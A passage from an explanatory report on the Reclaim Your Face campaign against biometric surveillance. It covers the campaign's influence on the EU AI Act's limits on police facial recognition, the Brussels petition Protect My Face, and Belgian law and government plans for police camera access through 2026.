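Reclaim Your Face cited four steps at EU level. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act with a partial ban on live remote biometric identification by the police. The coalition wrote that it had "managed to include in the draft a mention of a ban", after telling members of the Parliament about the initiative and winning their support. Some influence is plausible, because the Commission proposed the ban only five months after Margrethe Vestager had seen no need for additional rules on biometrics, in November 2020.

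The idea of a ban was older than the coalition. The Commission had considered one in 2020, according to ITPro's *Petition urges EU regulators to ban biometric mass surveillance*. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* reports that the Commission was already preparing rules on AI when the campaign went public. At most, the coalition helped to revive an option that the Commission had dropped.

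The initiative probably had the least influence on the second step. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. They made the call in a joint opinion on the AI Act that the Commission had requested. The Supervisor had already supported a moratorium in June 2020, months before the coalition existed, although the Forum writes that the two bodies "echoed" the campaign.

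In October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law. It called for a ban on processing biometric data for law enforcement where this "leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". The wording is close to the campaign's, which is some evidence that members had listened to it. However, they had begun work on the text in 2020, and they left out private companies, which the initiative had wanted to include.

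The coalition's best case for having influenced the Parliament dates from May 2022, when both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act announced their support for a ban. One of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, said he would table the amendments for a wider ban himself. Members of the coalition had met key negotiators beforehand, and on 10 May Reclaim Your Face and 53 organisations sent the Parliament an open letter. In the letter, published by Statewatch, they told MEPs that "over 70,000 EU citizens" were urging them to act. The coalition had promised supporters that it would use their signatures in this way.

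LDH and its French namesake both signed this letter. The signatories wanted the draft changed so that the ban covered private as well as public bodies, covered identification from recordings as well as live identification, and had no exceptions. Signing the letter is LDH's clearest known act of support at EU level for the coalition's demand, and it was a more specific commitment than being listed as a partner.

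Even in May 2022, the initiative's effect is hard to separate from other influences. The signatories included large organisations such as Access Now and Privacy International, which could reach politicians without a citizens' initiative. They also pointed to a separate call for a global ban, backed by more than 200 groups. No negotiator is reported to have credited the initiative's signatures. The coalition's meetings, letters and expertise probably mattered more than the signatures, which came to less than a tenth of the number required, although the initiative gave the coalition's members a reason to work together and something to talk about.

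In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a negotiating position close to the signatories' demands. It would have banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces for everyone, without exceptions, and allowed identification from recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's approval. The national governments wanted to keep exceptions for the police, and in the compromise of December 2023 they largely succeeded.

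### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5 bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed offence, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or environmental crime, if the maximum sentence for it in the country concerned is at least four years.

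The Act lets each state permit all, some or none of the exceptions, so police who want to use facial recognition to find a murder suspect in a railway station first need a national law that allows it. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority, limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency they may start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours and, if it is refused, stop and delete the data. They may not take a decision that harms someone on the basis of a match alone. These conditions limit how often the police can scan the station, but the software would still check every face in it during a scan.

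The Act meets the initiative's demand in some places and falls well short of it in others:

| The organisers' demand | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| A ban for public and private bodies | The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement |
| A ban on biometric identification, live or from recordings | Live identification only; identification from recordings is "high-risk" but legal |
| No exceptions, according to the annex | Three groups of exceptions |
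| A ban on development and trials as well as ordinary use | The ban covers use, including trials on the public, but not development |
| A ban on biometric profiling | Bans on inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and on emotion recognition at work and in education, with some exceptions |
| A ban that extends to online spaces | A ban on untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases |
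| An end to EU funding for research | No such provision |

The rule on collecting images comes closest to the demand, as it covers the method Clearview used to build its database. The Act falls furthest short of the demand on private companies. The ban on live identification does not apply to a supermarket that compares its customers' faces with those of known shoplifters, so only the GDPR restricts it, as before. Software that detects loitering, like the system in Como, is not prohibited as such either. Because the Act does not treat border control areas as publicly accessible, the ban would probably not have stopped the cameras that Tim Vandenput suggested for arrivals in Belgium.

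When police search recordings for a particular suspect, the Act requires them to seek approval within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. These rules are not yet in force. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

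How far the organisers failed depends partly on which of their texts the Act is compared with. A government could argue that the Act's conditions for police use satisfy the initiative's main objectives, which left room for necessary and proportionate uses, but not that they satisfy the annex.

### The dispute over the exceptions

Governments that want the exceptions cite urgency and safeguards. Facial recognition may find an abducted child in minutes, while officers searching footage by eye may need hours. According to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, the government has argued that the law permits facial recognition only in exceptional situations and that the GDPR and the AI Act contain firm guarantees for those situations, including some that apply before anyone uses a system.

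In the letter LDH signed, the coalition replied that the draft had so many exceptions that the ban "practically provides a legal basis" for uses that data protection law already prohibited. This is not quite right formally, at least for the final text, since a state still has to pass its own law. It is also hard to reconcile with the initiative's annex, in which the organisers had complained that existing law left states free to permit such uses. But the signatories had a political point, because once the EU has written down when live facial recognition is acceptable, a government that wants it can present its own bill as carrying out European law.

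LDH and the Liga voor Mensenrechten made a different objection on 31 January 2025, two days before the prohibitions took effect. According to The Brussels Times' *'Unacceptable risk'* (2025), they called the limits of the exceptions "very vague" and feared that the police could apply them to offences as minor as illegal dumping. The Act's list includes environmental crime, but the four-year minimum excludes offences that national law punishes lightly, so minor dumping is unlikely to qualify. The two leagues had a stronger argument when they asked what an authoritarian government would do with the same powers, because each state defines its own offences and sets its own maximum sentences.

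That concern became less hypothetical in Hungary in 2025. Viktor Orbán's government banned the Budapest Pride march, and the prospect of facial recognition intimidated people who wanted to take part, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*. Thousands marched anyway, and the police decided not to prosecute them, citing legal uncertainty. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign partner, concluded that such surveillance was spreading despite EU law. That conclusion supports enforcing the existing rules at least as much as adopting stricter ones.

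The campaign has also lost ground in countries where it once reported success. It had celebrated the German coalition agreement of November 2021, which ruled out biometric recognition in public. In July 2026, under a later government, the Bundestag approved AI cameras at railway stations, a decision Schwarzbeck reported with dismay in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (2026). In France, the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants in a protest movement. La Quadrature du Net responded in *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), demanding an outright ban rather than a better legal framework for the technology.

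### Protect My Face

LDH took the demand to the Brussels regional parliament in March 2023, when it launched the petition Protect My Face with the Liga and six other Brussels-based organisations. According to EDRi, they asked the Parliament to ban facial recognition in public places and for identification, and to grant them a hearing. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition and AI get the evil eye from community groups* quoted their argument that the technology "would make us permanently identifiable and monitored".

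The petition is much better evidence of LDH's own commitment than LDH's membership of the European coalition. LDH was one of eight organisations responsible for the petition, compared with 76 in the coalition, and the petition was addressed to politicians in its own city. The target was also easier to reach, since a regional petition does not need supporters in seven countries.

Its weakness was that the federal parliament makes the law on policing. A regional ban might have bound bodies that answer to the region, such as the public transport operator STIB, but probably not the federal police, who had run the tests at Zaventem and used Clearview. A hearing could still have put pressure on federal politicians.

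It is unclear how many people signed the petition, how many signatures it needed, or whether the organisations obtained their hearing. In 2024 LDH staged a mock trial about facial recognition called *On vous voit* ("We see you"). The petition does not seem to have produced a ban, because LDH and the Liga were still calling for one in January 2025.

### What Belgian law allows

Belgium's camera act of 2007, whose only exception is for number plates, applies to private operators and most public bodies. Police cameras fall under the 1992 act on the police function, which still has the gap on facial recognition that the COC found in 2019. Because the AI Act permits live identification only where a national law authorises it in detail, the police still cannot lawfully use it on the crowd in a Belgian station.

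In September 2024 the COC's chair, Frank Schuermans, said that the police could use facial recognition software to search for a suspect after the event, within a judicial investigation, if they compared the suspect's face only with the police's own photographs. He said they could not film all passengers arriving at Zaventem and run the software on them, or search for a face across the internet.

The Brussels Times' *Belgian police may use facial recognition software, but not always* also quoted Kati Verstrepen, the Liga's president, who did not object to this limited use because it concerned people "heavily suspected of committing a crime". Her position was milder than that of Protect My Face, whose organisers wanted to stop the authorities from using the technology to identify people at all. The newspaper calls her organisation the Human Rights League in English, so her position could easily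 be misattributed to LDH.

The police have practical reasons to want more software. The Brussels Times, citing the Flemish newspaper Het Nieuwsblad, reported that the police in Ghent and Aalst confirmed using Briefcam, an Israeli program, to search footage for features such as a red hoodie, which saved them hours of viewing. They said they did not use it to recognise faces. Briefcam can do that, and the city of Kortrijk, which also bought it, said it had switched the function off. Where the police already have such a program, only the law and their own restraint keep them from using it on faces.

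According to a record published by La Chambre, the Flemish socialist member of parliament Kris Verduyckt told Vincent Van Quickenborne, then justice minister, that even after a hearing on the subject he still did not know when facial recognition was allowed. Rosamunde van Brakel, a researcher quoted in VUB's *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces*, said that Belgium had yet to have a serious debate about the technology.

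### What the federal government plans

In December 2024 the outgoing justice minister, Paul Van Tigchelt, proposed a bill that would have let the police use real-time facial recognition. The bill was one reason for LDH's statement the following month, in which the two leagues asked for a ban and for a parliamentary debate with experts and civil society. The bill seems to have gone no further before a new government took office in February 2025.

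In that government's coalition agreement, the parties similarly promised "a concrete policy" on such technologies following the AI Act's entry into force, according to Euronews (2025). The police could try new applications, possibly including facial recognition to find convicts and suspects, within a "strict and precisely defined legal framework". This is close to what the Reclaim Your Face coalition had feared, that a government would take the exceptions as its starting point. The agreement also revives the supervised trials that Vandenput had favoured in 2022 and that the initiative had wanted to prohibit.

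The agreement remains the clearest statement of the government's plans for facial recognition. So far the government has concentrated on giving the police access to more cameras. The interior minister, Bernard Quintin, arranged with the national railway company for officers to watch live footage from stations. Previously they could only request recordings. He argued that they could now respond faster to a theft or a fight, according to Belga News Agency's *Police given access to live CCTV footage from stations to tackle crime*. The police also aimed to have live access to STIB's cameras by the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Police in Brussels will soon have live access to CCTV*.

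On 3 December 2026 the Chamber of Representatives passed a bill by Quintin that gives the police easier access to live surveillance camera footage. They may watch the cameras live, and rewind the footage, when they need to intervene immediately. The governing parties voted for the bill. The French-speaking Socialists, the far-left PTB and the Greens voted against, while the far-right Vlaams Belang and Anders, the renamed Open Vld, abstained. Aktualności.BE's *Policja z łatwiejszym dostępem do obrazu z kamer na żywo* (2026), which gives these details, mentions no power to recognise faces.

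The new law does not appear to legalise biometric mass surveillance in the campaign's sense, because an officer watching a screen is not carrying it out. But it does make live facial recognition easier to introduce later. That requires cameras, software and a database of faces. Belgian police have photographs of suspects, some forces have software that can recognise faces, and more forces will now have live pictures. They still lack a law that lets them combine the three, and LDH wants parliament to refuse them one.
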